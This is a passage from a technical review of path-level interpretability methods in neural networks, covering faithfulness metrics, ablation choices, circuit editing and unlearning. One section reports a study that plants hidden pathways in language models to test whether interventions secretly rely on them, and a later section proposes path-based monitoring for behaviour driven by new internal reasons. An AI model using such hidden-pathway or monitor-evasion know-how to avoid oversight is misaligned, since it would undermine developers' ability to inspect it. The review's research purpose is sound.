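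Reporting interaction is the better default because it takes little extra computation. Once the two ordinary runs are done, measuring both NIE and PIE takes two patched runs per component instead of one, and their difference is INT. Removing interaction makes sense when the research question determines which paths should be free to respond. A researcher who wants to know which heads write the name in ordinary use should hold the backup heads fixed. Testing whether deleting those heads would disable the behaviour requires letting the backups respond, and in GPT-2 small they preserve most of it.

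## How the choice of graph, counterfactual and metric changes the result

Before computing a score, an analyst decides whether backup heads may respond, draws the graph, picks the values that replace the real ones, and chooses how to turn many outputs into one number. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven circuit studies on six such choices and found that no two had made the same combination.

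### The units on the graph

Which paths an analyst can test depends on which nodes they include in the graph. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues list several ways to rewrite a network that leave its function unchanged but create more paths to test. The analyst can split an attention layer into heads, an activation into token positions, or a vector into its projection onto a subspace and the remainder.

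The same freedom can create paths that cancel. Suppose an input $x$ goes straight to the output, and an analyst redraws this edge as

$$x = 2x - x$$

If $x$ moves from 0 to 1, writing it as $2x - x$ turns a single contribution of 1 into contributions of +2 and −1. Writing it as $101x - 100x$ gives +101 and −100. Both versions satisfy completeness and compute the same function, so neither property limits how much cancellation an analyst can find. A real network could also be built this way, with two copies of a neuron whose outgoing weights are $2w$ and $-w$ instead of one neuron with weight $w$. Cancellation therefore depends on how the network is wired, not only on the function it computes. For the silent neuron in the digit classifier, the nodes were the trained network's own neurons, which is a more natural choice than an arbitrary split. In a graph of learned features, the amount of cancellation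 also depends on the extra model that supplied the features.

Another reason to give all unimportant paths the same counterfactual input is that a graph can be rewritten without changing what the network computes. For example, an edge that carries $x$ can be split into two parts that carry $2x$ and $-x$. If both parts are replaced with their values on an input where $x$ is 3, they sum to $6 - 3 = 3$, the same as replacing the original edge. If they use separate inputs, where $x$ is 3 and 10, they sum to $6 - 10 = -4$, which may be a value $x$ never takes.

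The level of detail also affects how well a finished circuit scores. Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, but tested it by averaging out whole heads, which gave a score of 87%. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the score rose substantially. Their test that used the specified token positions matched the original hypothesis most closely. Its median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Tests that treated all positions alike gave lower scores.

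### What a replacement value removes

Setting an activation to zero removes all the information it carries, while replacing it with its average, or with its value on a similar prompt, removes only the information that varies between prompts. This choice can change which circuit counts as correct, even in a model whose program is known.

Miller and colleagues show that the choice of counterfactual can change which edges belong to a circuit. Their example is a tiny compiled transformer that outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge into its attention head matters only because it carries the positions of the tokens. These positions are the same for every input, so replacing the edge's value with one from another input (resampling) leaves the output unchanged, while replacing it with zero (zero ablation) makes the output wrong. The edge therefore belongs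 to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

This explains why, in its first tests, ACDC recovered such circuits exactly with zeros but did poorly with counterfactual values. The reference circuits contained edges that only zero ablation requires. After Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuits to match the ablation method, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered them all perfectly. For IOI, they suggest using zeros if the circuit should include whatever determines that a name comes next, and averages if researchers take that for granted.

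Noise has a similar effect to zeros in the experiment on number ranges. Using noise as the counterfactual implicated heads 5.6 and 6.1, but using a different number did not. For head 5.6, noise shifted the predictions by a KL divergence of 0.025, compared with 0.011 for a different number. Among completions that were numbers, the shifts were only 0.006 and 0.008, which fits the suggestion that this head helps the model detect a number. Noise in every head cut the rate of numerical completions from 88.1% to 26.9%, while a different number left it at 88.1%.

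Smaller choices also affected the IOI circuit's score. The score rose steadily as more sentences went into the averages, and it was lower when heads were replaced with values from a single other prompt instead of averages.

*Beyond Patching* proposes a way to find components without a counterfactual. It collects gradients over paraphrases of the same prompt, finds the directions the gradients share, and ranks components by how much of those directions lies in their weights. This method requires choosing a set of paraphrases instead of a counterfactual. It ranks components rather than paths, and its evaluation still replaces activations with corrupted ones.

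### Activations the model never produces

Path patching creates mixed states that no input could produce, and ordinary patching often does as well. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains why with a geometric example. Suppose a model's normal activations fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. The paper also reports that three common kinds of intervention all moved activations in real models away from their normal distribution.

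This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. It is harmful to a claim about mechanism if the unusual activation switches on a part of the network that normal inputs never use. Grant and colleagues construct a small example with three ReLU units, in which a positive total means class A. The experimenter takes activations from class B and adds the average difference between the classes:

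| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first case, after patching | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second case, after patching | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change B to A, but the first does so only through unit 3, which is inactive on every normal input. Moving the patched activation to the nearest point between the two genuine A activations turns unit 3 off, and the answer no longer changes. Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the abnormal state caused the effect. But that point is the midpoint of the two A activations, which also has a total of zero, so the corrected state is not a normal example of class A either.

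In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers can detect such cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways do nothing on any of the test prompts, so switching them off after a successful intervention shows whether it relied on them.

Distance from normal activations did not work as a way to detect successes that came through a planted pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures ranked such a success as more abnormal than a genuine one only 21% to 46% of the time, worse than guessing. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking change can change the answer through a hidden pathway, while genuine successes often need a larger one.

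Their own test reruns the patched model with each later MLP neuron restricted to the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. The test ranked the two kinds of success correctly 82% to 100% of the time when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. But when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was abnormal, it was right 39% to 70% of the time in the three larger models.

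In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. This is reassuring only about out-of-range neurons, because in the models with planted pathways the same check caught 80% to 94% of those cases but at most 2.6% of the cases with abnormal combinations. The check also did not cover pathways through attention.

Optimised interventions deserve more suspicion. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction in activation space so that replacing the activation along it changes the answer as intended. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways drove neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes came mainly through those pathways. Methods that train a mask over edges also optimise the output, so they may have the same problem.

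### Baselines and integration points

For gradient methods, the baseline serves as the counterfactual. Liu and colleagues repeated their analysis of the silent neuron's paths to the score for "3" with four baselines: a black image, a grey one, a white one, and the average of all the validation images. The neuron's gross positive and negative contributions changed little, but its small net contribution did change. They also compared the strongest 10, 100 and 1,000 paths under the black baseline with those under each of the other baselines, and generally found that about 80% or more were the same.

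These comparisons leave out nearly half of the 1,012 images. In those images, the neuron was inactive at every point on the integration line, so all its paths scored zero. The evidence for stable rankings therefore comes only from images where the neuron was active somewhere on the line, and from one neuron in a small network.

On most images, almost every path also kept its sign. On a few, almost every path changed sign at once because the neuron's activation for the image lay between its activations for the two baselines. Suppose the activation is 1 for black, 3 for the image and 5 for grey. Going from black to the image raises the activation by 2, and going from grey to the image lowers it by 2. A path with a downstream weight of 1 then contributes +2 with the black baseline and −2 with the grey one. Both signs are correct, since one integral accounts for an increase and the other for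 a decrease, but calling the path "excitatory" without naming the baseline would be misleading.

The number of integration points needs its own check, because the path contributions can add up to the right total even when individual ones are wrong. With only 8 points, the contributions of all the network's paths summed to within 1% of the change in output, but the silent neuron's paths all scored exactly zero on 179 images. With 16 points, this happened on 38 images.

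### From many outputs to one number

A faithfulness score can depend on whether logit differences are averaged over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives $2/2.25$, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gives substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit, which matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Some single prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

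Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues usually warn against letting errors cancel across examples, but they describe a case where researchers might want this. They imagine asking a model which of two animals is bigger. A component that merely favours common animal names helps on some of these prompts, but hurts on the same prompts when "bigger" is replaced with "smaller". If the test set contains both versions, comparing average losses makes the component look unimportant. This is useful when studying where the model stores facts about animals.

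The denominator can also make a hypothesis look better than it is. If a model is usually right and confident, the counterfactual input raises its loss so much that even a poor hypothesis appears to explain nearly 100% by comparison. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest comparing with the loss of a uniform guess instead.

The word "faithfulness" can also refer to different experiments. Miller and colleagues distinguish four, which bear on sufficiency or necessity:

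| Starting run | What the experimenter replaces | Expected result | Property tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Everything outside the circuit | Performance stays | Sufficiency |
| Counterfactual | The circuit | Performance returns | Sufficiency |
| Clean | The circuit | Performance disappears | Necessity |
| Counterfactual | Everything outside the circuit | Performance stays absent | Necessity |

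The first two are not interchangeable, as the "Nobel Peace Prize" example showed, because only the first blocks the edges outside the circuit.

### Whether a better score means a better circuit

A score that changes with the method might still rank circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) by comparing circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit by KL divergence on one set of prompts, then checked how often its answer matched the full model's on new prompts. For the year task, they instead counted how often the circuit gave a later year. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better score does worse on the new prompts.

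The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs among circuits from four discovery methods on four tasks in ordinary language models. Edge-SP trains a mask over the edges. Only the replacement values used for the score vary; the check on new prompts always uses values from other prompts.

| Method | Values from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
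| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

Miller and colleagues showed that the ablation method changes a circuit's score and which circuit counts as correct. These results show that it can also reverse the order of two circuits. A separate experiment on the year task compared circuits made by swapping components at random. Ablating with zeros misranked 53.4% of pairs, compared with 4.4% when ablating with values from other prompts.

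Most of the errors in the first column are between circuits that performed almost equally well, with the wrongly favoured one worse by only 0.9 to 2 percentage points on average. Using zeros led to larger losses, averaging nearly 12 points for Edge-SP. Changing the metric did not eliminate the errors. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, the worse circuit scored better on all three of KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference, and in 144 of these it was worse by at least 5 points.

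Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the unusual inputs that the parts inside a circuit receive once everything outside it has changed. For 100 persistent misrankings, they restored the intact model's signals on some connections outside the circuits. In 96 cases, at least one restoration corrected the ranking on both the original and the new prompts. In 60 cases, it was enough to restore about 5% of the connection groups, typically the excluded inputs to a single node. The search had up to 50 attempts per pair, so the strength of this evidence depends on how easily the same search would overturn a correct ranking.

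The study judges the quality of circuits by a check on new prompts, which also uses ablation. The check compares only answers, so a circuit can match more of the model's answers while its probabilities are further from the model's. It doesn't show that the better circuit computes those answers in the same way as the full model. The study is strong evidence against choosing between circuits based on small differences in faithfulness, but it cannot identify the true mechanism.

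### Several explanations for one network

There may be no single correct circuit to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could check every possible circuit. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran each of its circuits with everything else removed and found 85 that gave the right answer every time.

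They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that are consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also took two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that respond to interventions exactly as the algorithm's steps would. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

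Many of the 85 circuits may differ only slightly, because a circuit that still works with one harmless extra connection counts as another circuit. But the two algorithms take different intermediate steps, and the standard tests could not determine which one the network uses. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

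A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones gave a similar result. Méloux and colleagues could not enumerate all its circuits, but they found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Repeated ACDC runs on one task return different circuits, which suggests that large language models might have the same problem, but the question is still open.

An explanation doesn't have to be unique to support claims about what a model will do, provided it has passed a test on the relevant inputs. Méloux and colleagues consider it reasonable not to require uniqueness if an explanation predicts the model's behavior or lets someone control it. They compare this to physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. However, passing a test doesn't show that the model uses that particular algorithm, because another explanation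 may pass the same test. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't solve this problem, since simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

### Checks to expect in a path-level claim

A reader can reasonably ask for the following:

- The paper names the nodes, says which routes stay open during patching, and tests the circuit at the level at which it describes it. A claim about edges needs edge ablation.
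- It says what the counterfactual leaves unchanged and repeats the main result with a second plausible one. For an integral, this means a second baseline and enough points for the individual paths to settle, as well as their sum.
- It reports the spread of scores across prompts and the worst cases alongside the average.
- It tests the whole set of paths together, for necessity as well as sufficiency.
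- It checks whether patched activations drive later neurons outside their normal range, and tries the intervention in other contexts, as Grant and colleagues recommend.
- It compares the circuit with others of the same size. If several do equally well, the paper should claim to have found a sufficient set of paths, not *the* mechanism.

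## Whether path-level explanations help to diagnose and correct a model

An explanation can pass all of these checks and still be of no practical use. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed path patching partly to support practical tasks, but they state that their experiments provide no evidence about such tasks. They expect the unexplained effect to be an incomplete guide to an explanation's quality, much as a language model's training loss only partly predicts its performance on later tasks.

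### Judging an explanation by what people can do with it

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging explanations by the decisions and interventions they make possible. An explanation is actionable if it leads people to do something they would not otherwise have done, for a purpose outside interpretability research. The two dimensions of actionability are concreteness, or how precisely researchers specify the action, and validation, or how much evidence there is that it works. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" is low on both, while a fully specified edit that nobody has tried is concrete but not validated.

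Orgad and colleagues rate the IOI circuit and ACDC low on both dimensions, although they value this research as groundwork. They object that circuit discovery tends to yield findings like "layers 7 and 9 interact together", when a developer needs to know what to fix.

They recommend comparing the results of an intervention on a model with those of ordinary methods such as prompting and fine-tuning, and checking that unrelated abilities survive. Path methods also need to be compared with interventions on whole components, because beating fine-tuning would show that looking inside the model was worthwhile, but not that the paths contributed anything.

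### What a path could add

A component usually has several uses, and a path-level explanation shows which one to block. In GPT-2 small, for example, heads 0.1 and 3.0 each have a helpful effect through the values of the S-inhibition heads and a harmful effect through their keys. Ablating either head removes both effects, while cutting only its link to the keys would remove the harmful one.

Suppose A and B feed M, M feeds C and D, and all the effects add. The path A → M → C contributes 4 to a harmful output. The other three paths contribute to a useful output: 1 for A → M → D, 2 for B → M → C and 3 for B → M → D.

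| What the experimenter cuts | Harmful effect removed | Useful effect lost |
|---|---|---|
| Component M | 4 | 6 |
| Edge M → C | 4 | 2 |
| Edge A → M | 4 | 1 |
| Path A → M → C | 4 | 0 |

The advantage disappears if the harmful and useful signals share the whole path, and a backup route may restore the harmful output after the cut. Path cuts are also harder to make permanent, because changing M's weights affects every component that uses M's output. The model would have to compute M twice, once with A's signal for D and once without it for C.

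The closest demonstration so far is the LSTM experiment by Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, in which blocking a distracting noun's main path improved verb agreement. But they blocked the path by fixing whole nodes at that noun's position.

### Cutting edges to remove a behaviour

In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) tried to stop GPT-2 small from writing toxic text by cutting edges in its computational graph. Their graph does not separate a head's query, key and value, so it has 11,611 edges. They trained a mask over the edges to keep the loss low on ordinary web text and raise it on toxic posts from the forum 4chan, with a penalty for each edge cut. One version replaced the signals on 12 edges with zeros, and another replaced those on 84 edges with averages.

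They compared the results with fine-tuning on the same two goals and with task arithmetic, which fine-tunes a copy of the model on toxic text and then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model's weights. A classifier scored the toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 to 1. Lower values are better in the two loss columns.

| Model | Toxicity after toxic prompts | Toxicity on the worst prompts | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text that follows toxic text |
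|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 edges cut | 0.328 | 0.567 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 edges cut | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.351 | 0.631 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.009 | 0.008 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

Cutting edges barely harmed the model but left much of its toxicity. Fine-tuning removed nearly all the toxicity but made the model much worse at continuing ordinary text after a toxic passage. A fairer comparison would also include a fine-tuned model that is as toxic as the edited ones.

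The edits did worse by Li and colleagues' definition of removing a behaviour, which requires a high loss on toxic text. Cutting 12 edges raised this loss only from 4.954 to 5.027, and cutting 84 lowered it to 4.895. Fine-tuning raised it to 11.817. The edited models write less toxic text, but they still predict it about as well as before.

Li and colleagues argue that edges are better targets than components because components have several uses. They did not ablate whole heads or MLP layers for comparison, so we can't credit the low side damage to working with edges. Ablating components can also be selective. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6 and its arithmetic score by 60.2. A score labelled "GEN", apparently for general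 ability, fell by only 1.0. Removing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 6. An edge method would have to improve on results like these to justify its extra complexity.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how models complete sentences that depend on whether something is alive. It uses a different control, which compares the edges with the highest EAP-IG scores with other highly ranked edges. In Qwen 3 4B, ablating the top 20 edges reduced faithfulness to 0.015, while ablating the most damaging alternative set of 20 left it at 0.583. The top 20 edges therefore matter far more for this behaviour than the alternatives tested, but the control does not measure whether ablating them harms other behaviours.

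The edges in a faithful circuit may not be the best ones to cut to remove a behaviour. Li and colleagues point out that a set of edges sufficient to produce a behaviour runs from input to output, but stopping the behaviour requires cutting every route. They searched for such a cut in a small digit classifier, using 30 images of a 3. Removing 400 of about 38,000 edges reduced accuracy on new images of a 3 from nearly perfect to 21%, about the level of guessing. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 99% to 97%. Each edge in that network is a single weight, so the cut is easy to make permanent.

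### Removing a misleading cue from a classifier

The clearest practical success of a circuit method comes from using finer components rather than paths. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses sparse autoencoders, extra models that rewrite a network's activations as sums of a few features that people can often interpret. The researchers trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender.

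Their correction procedure, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's accuracy, and keep the strongest ones as the circuit.
2. Have a person examine the texts that activate each feature and the words it promotes, then judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the original data.

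Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the circuit's 67 features irrelevant. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so a classifier that ignores gender should match the gender labels about 50% of the time.

| Method | Accuracy on profession | Match with gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
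| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Concept bottleneck probing, the main competing method, classifies a text by how closely the model's representation of it matches a list of concepts. SHIFT beat it on all three measures. SHIFT also did better in the worst group than removing features chosen with the gender labels, which SHIFT doesn't use. In a 2025 conference talk, Marks and colleagues described SHIFT as matching a classifier trained on unbiased data. With retraining, SHIFT does match that classifier's overall accuracy, but its accuracy in the worst group is 2.9 percentage points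 lower.

This result scores high on both of Orgad and colleagues' dimensions, because the circuit led to specific removals and a test confirmed the benefit. However, SHIFT selects features by their individual effects and sets each one to zero, which blocks every path through it. The correction does not use the circuit's edges. A path-specific version could keep a gender feature where it helps to interpret a pronoun and block it only on its way to the classifier, but Marks and colleagues did not try this.

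A better set of features may help further. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaces the general autoencoders with ones trained for a specialised subject, and reports 90.2% accuracy on profession and 88.5% in the worst group. The comparison may favour the new autoencoders, because the paper used labels from the balanced data to choose which of their features to remove. Its baseline figures are identical to those Marks and colleagues got when they used human judgement to choose the features.

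### Locating a fact and choosing where to edit it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that using causal tracing to locate where a model stores a fact gave almost no help in choosing where to edit the model to change that fact. Causal tracing is a form of denoising. The experimenter adds noise to the name in a prompt such as "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", then restores the activations of a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability of "Spain" returns.

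"Does Localization Inform Editing?" traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and then used ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of one MLP layer, to make the model give false answers. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work better in layers with a large tracing effect. In layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

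In case inserting a falsehood was the wrong task for tracing, Hase and colleagues also tested four others: erasing a fact, strengthening it, restoring the answer that the model gives to the noisy prompt, and making the model answer the noisy prompt correctly. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in editing success. The connection was strongest in the last task, which resembles tracing most closely, but always editing an early or middle MLP layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

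Their explanation is that many layers could store a fact, but only some of them do. Information accumulates in the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Tracing shows where the information is during normal processing, which may not be where an edit would be most effective. The experiments covered two models, short factual prompts and effects of whole layers, so they don't rule out a benefit from tracing paths.

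A successful edit is also weak evidence that researchers have found the right location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, developed a way to find the best edit at any given location. In one case where the evidence for a location looked strong, they found that the best edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the full model.

### Editing where the model looks up a fact

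Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the success of an edit depends on how the components to edit are located. They distinguish components that look up a fact from components that turn it into an answer. Methods that measure effects only on the output tend to select the second kind, and editing those may suppress an answer in one format while leaving the fact available in another.

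For CounterFact, a dataset of many kinds of facts, the researchers used path patching to find the components that look up facts. They first patched the direct links from heads and MLP layers to the logits to find the components that extract the answer. They then patched the links from MLP layers to those components and selected the MLP layers with the largest effects. They fine-tuned only these layers to replace 16 or 64 facts. Averaged over three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the new answers carried over to multiple-choice questions and reworded prompts better than with causal tracing or unrestricted fine-tuning, and fewer similar facts changed by mistake.

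This is the most direct evidence here that information about paths can improve a correction. But Guo and colleagues used path patching only to choose which layers to edit, and changing a layer's weights affects every path through it. The advantage also varied between tests. When they removed weights instead of fine-tuning them, they found no significant results on reworded prompts or similar facts.

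Their most detailed figures come from a second task, in which the model had to forget which athletes play basketball. For this task, they found the lookup layers by training simple classifiers to predict the sport from the activations and identifying the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose fastest, rather than by path patching.

| Weights that training could change | Basketball answers left, original prompt | Basketball answers left, multiple choice | Other athletes still correct | General knowledge score |
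|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLP layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| All weights | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |

Restricting training to the wrong location was much worse than not restricting it. When the location was chosen with attribution patching, a gradient estimate of activation patching, the model seemed to forget everything if tested with the original prompt, but it still gave three-quarters of the answers in multiple-choice form. Training only the lookup layers worked better than unrestricted training, though the improvement was much smaller than the harm from choosing the wrong location.

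Guo and colleagues also edited models to change the sports they associated with selected athletes, retrained the models on half of the original facts and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits based on causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Unrestricted edits and randomly placed edits did about as well as lookup-layer edits on this test. On CounterFact, retraining recovered no more than 7% of the facts after any type of edit, so the test could not distinguish between the methods.

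The two sets of results are compatible because Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing an individual fact shows where to edit that fact, while Guo and colleagues chose one set of layers for a whole group of facts. For the sports facts, they chose layers 2 to 7 or 2 to 8, depending on the model. This choice fits the earlier advice to edit early or middle MLP layers regardless of the tracing results. Showing that path patching adds something would require comparing the layers it selects with a fixed choice of early and middle layers.

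### Circuits in unlearning

Unlearning aims to remove selected knowledge while keeping the rest, so it depends on knowing which parts of a network the two share. *CLUE* (2025) finds one circuit for the knowledge to forget and another for the knowledge to retain. It converts each circuit into a logical formula and solves the two formulas together to sort neurons into forget, retain and conflict groups. Separating paths could help most with conflict neurons, because ablating them damages the knowledge to retain as well as the knowledge to forget. However, CLUE uses the circuits to classify neurons rather than to cut individual paths.

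*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) also uses edge scores to choose components. It scores edges with EAP-IG, adds up the scores of the edges into each MLP layer, and selects the five layers with the highest totals. For questions about hazardous biology in Llama-3.1-8B, these five include the last three of the model's 32 layers. Guo and colleagues' results suggest checking whether such late layers store the knowledge or only help to express it, although the two studies concern different kinds of knowledge.

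Edge scores may be more useful for predicting how an intervention will turn out. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) describes how the circuits for easy-to-unlearn and hard-to-unlearn examples differ, and turns those differences into a difficulty score. Developers could use this score to identify difficult examples in advance, which is a practical form of diagnosis.

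It is hard to check whether any of these methods finds the right place, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a piece of knowledge. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that using one attribution method to judge another shows only whether they agree. It therefore fixes the storage location before the model sees the data, so researchers have a known answer to compare with. It also cites later research that extends Hase and colleagues' negative finding to unlearning, where targeting the parameters that localisation methods select did not improve results.

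Even an edit at the best location may cause side damage. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) used the same data and the same three unlearning algorithms throughout and varied only the model. With each algorithm, unlearning caused less side damage in models where the unwanted knowledge was more separate from the rest. If two kinds of knowledge share most of their paths, a more precise map of those paths cannot separate them.

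*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) warns against settling on a localisation before fine-tuning, because the components that matter can change as the weights change. It finds that gradient-based methods are better at predicting which components will matter afterwards.

### Why a located structure may not respond

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, study why changing an activation along a direction associated with a concept often fails to make a model express that concept. For a small change $v$, they show that

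$$\text{change in the concept's probability} \approx \sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\text{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

Here $J$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation, and $r$ is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and the correlation are weighted by the model's current probabilities. The three factors are:

- **Capacity:** how strongly the change affects the output at all.
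- **Responsiveness:** how much room the context leaves for promoting the concept. If the concept's tokens have a total probability $P$, this factor is $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, which is 0.5 when $P$ is 50% but only 0.01 when $P$ is 0.01%.
- **Alignment:** whether the change favours the concept's tokens over others.

In tests with 50 concepts and four language models, low capacity reduced the intervention's effect by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make the intervention suppress the concept it was meant to promote. Few directions affect the output, and they vary with the context. The median was the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. Restricting the search for a concept's direction to those directions improved control over the output by 17% to 118%, while accuracy in detecting the concept fell by only 3%.

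These experiments concern directions in activation space, not paths, but they help to explain why finding a concept inside a model is not enough to control it. $J$ adds up all the paths from the activation to the logits, so capacity can be low because strong paths cancel, as they do in the silent neuron's net score. Blocking one path could then work where changing the whole activation does not.

### Predicting failures and helping people

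Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues propose two practical uses of path patching that they did not test. The first is to detect when a model produces a familiar behaviour for a new reason. If a set of paths explains a behaviour throughout training but no longer explains it after deployment, that would be a reason to investigate, even if the outputs look the same. Such a monitor would need a suitable counterfactual for each new input. It might also raise false alarms, since models can often reach the same fact by more than one route.

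Their second proposal is to use an explanation to construct adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model fail. Researchers could then measure how the success of these examples depends on the unexplained effect, and so learn how accurate an explanation has to be for this purpose. They could naturally start with BERT's errors after verbs such as "love" and "hate", using the suggested cause to predict which new sentences would mislead the model and then testing those predictions.

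None of the experiments above compares how well people understand a model from its paths, its edges or its components. In a study by Marks and colleagues, crowdworkers rated features as significantly easier to interpret than neurons, but these ratings do not measure whether the features helped anyone with a task. SHIFT comes closer to testing this because people chose which features to remove, but those people were the researchers who had designed the method.

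Orgad and colleagues recommend measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions, speed or reliance on a model, and note that earlier studies found no reliable improvement. An experiment could test this for paths by giving three groups of developers the same faulty model. One group would also get a list of components, another a graph of edges and the third a set of complete paths. Each group would predict the model's answers on new inputs, choose an intervention and predict its side effects. The extra detail in paths would be worthwhile if the group that had them made better predictions or less damaging repairs in the same time.

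## Whether path attribution improves accuracy, compression or training

Developers could also use attribution scores to make a model smaller, cheaper to train or more accurate. Several studies have tried this, but they scored components or edges, so their gains are not evidence that scoring whole paths would help.

### Pruning image classifiers

Pruning removes parts of a trained network to save memory and computation. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, chose the parts to remove with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the score for one output and passes it backwards, dividing each neuron's relevance $R_j$ among its inputs in proportion to what they supplied:

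$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ times its weight to neuron $j$, and $z_j$ is the sum of these products over all of $j$'s inputs. If a neuron with a relevance of 8 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, those inputs get relevances of 6 and 2. Under this basic rule, a neuron's relevance is the sum of the contributions of every path from it to the output.

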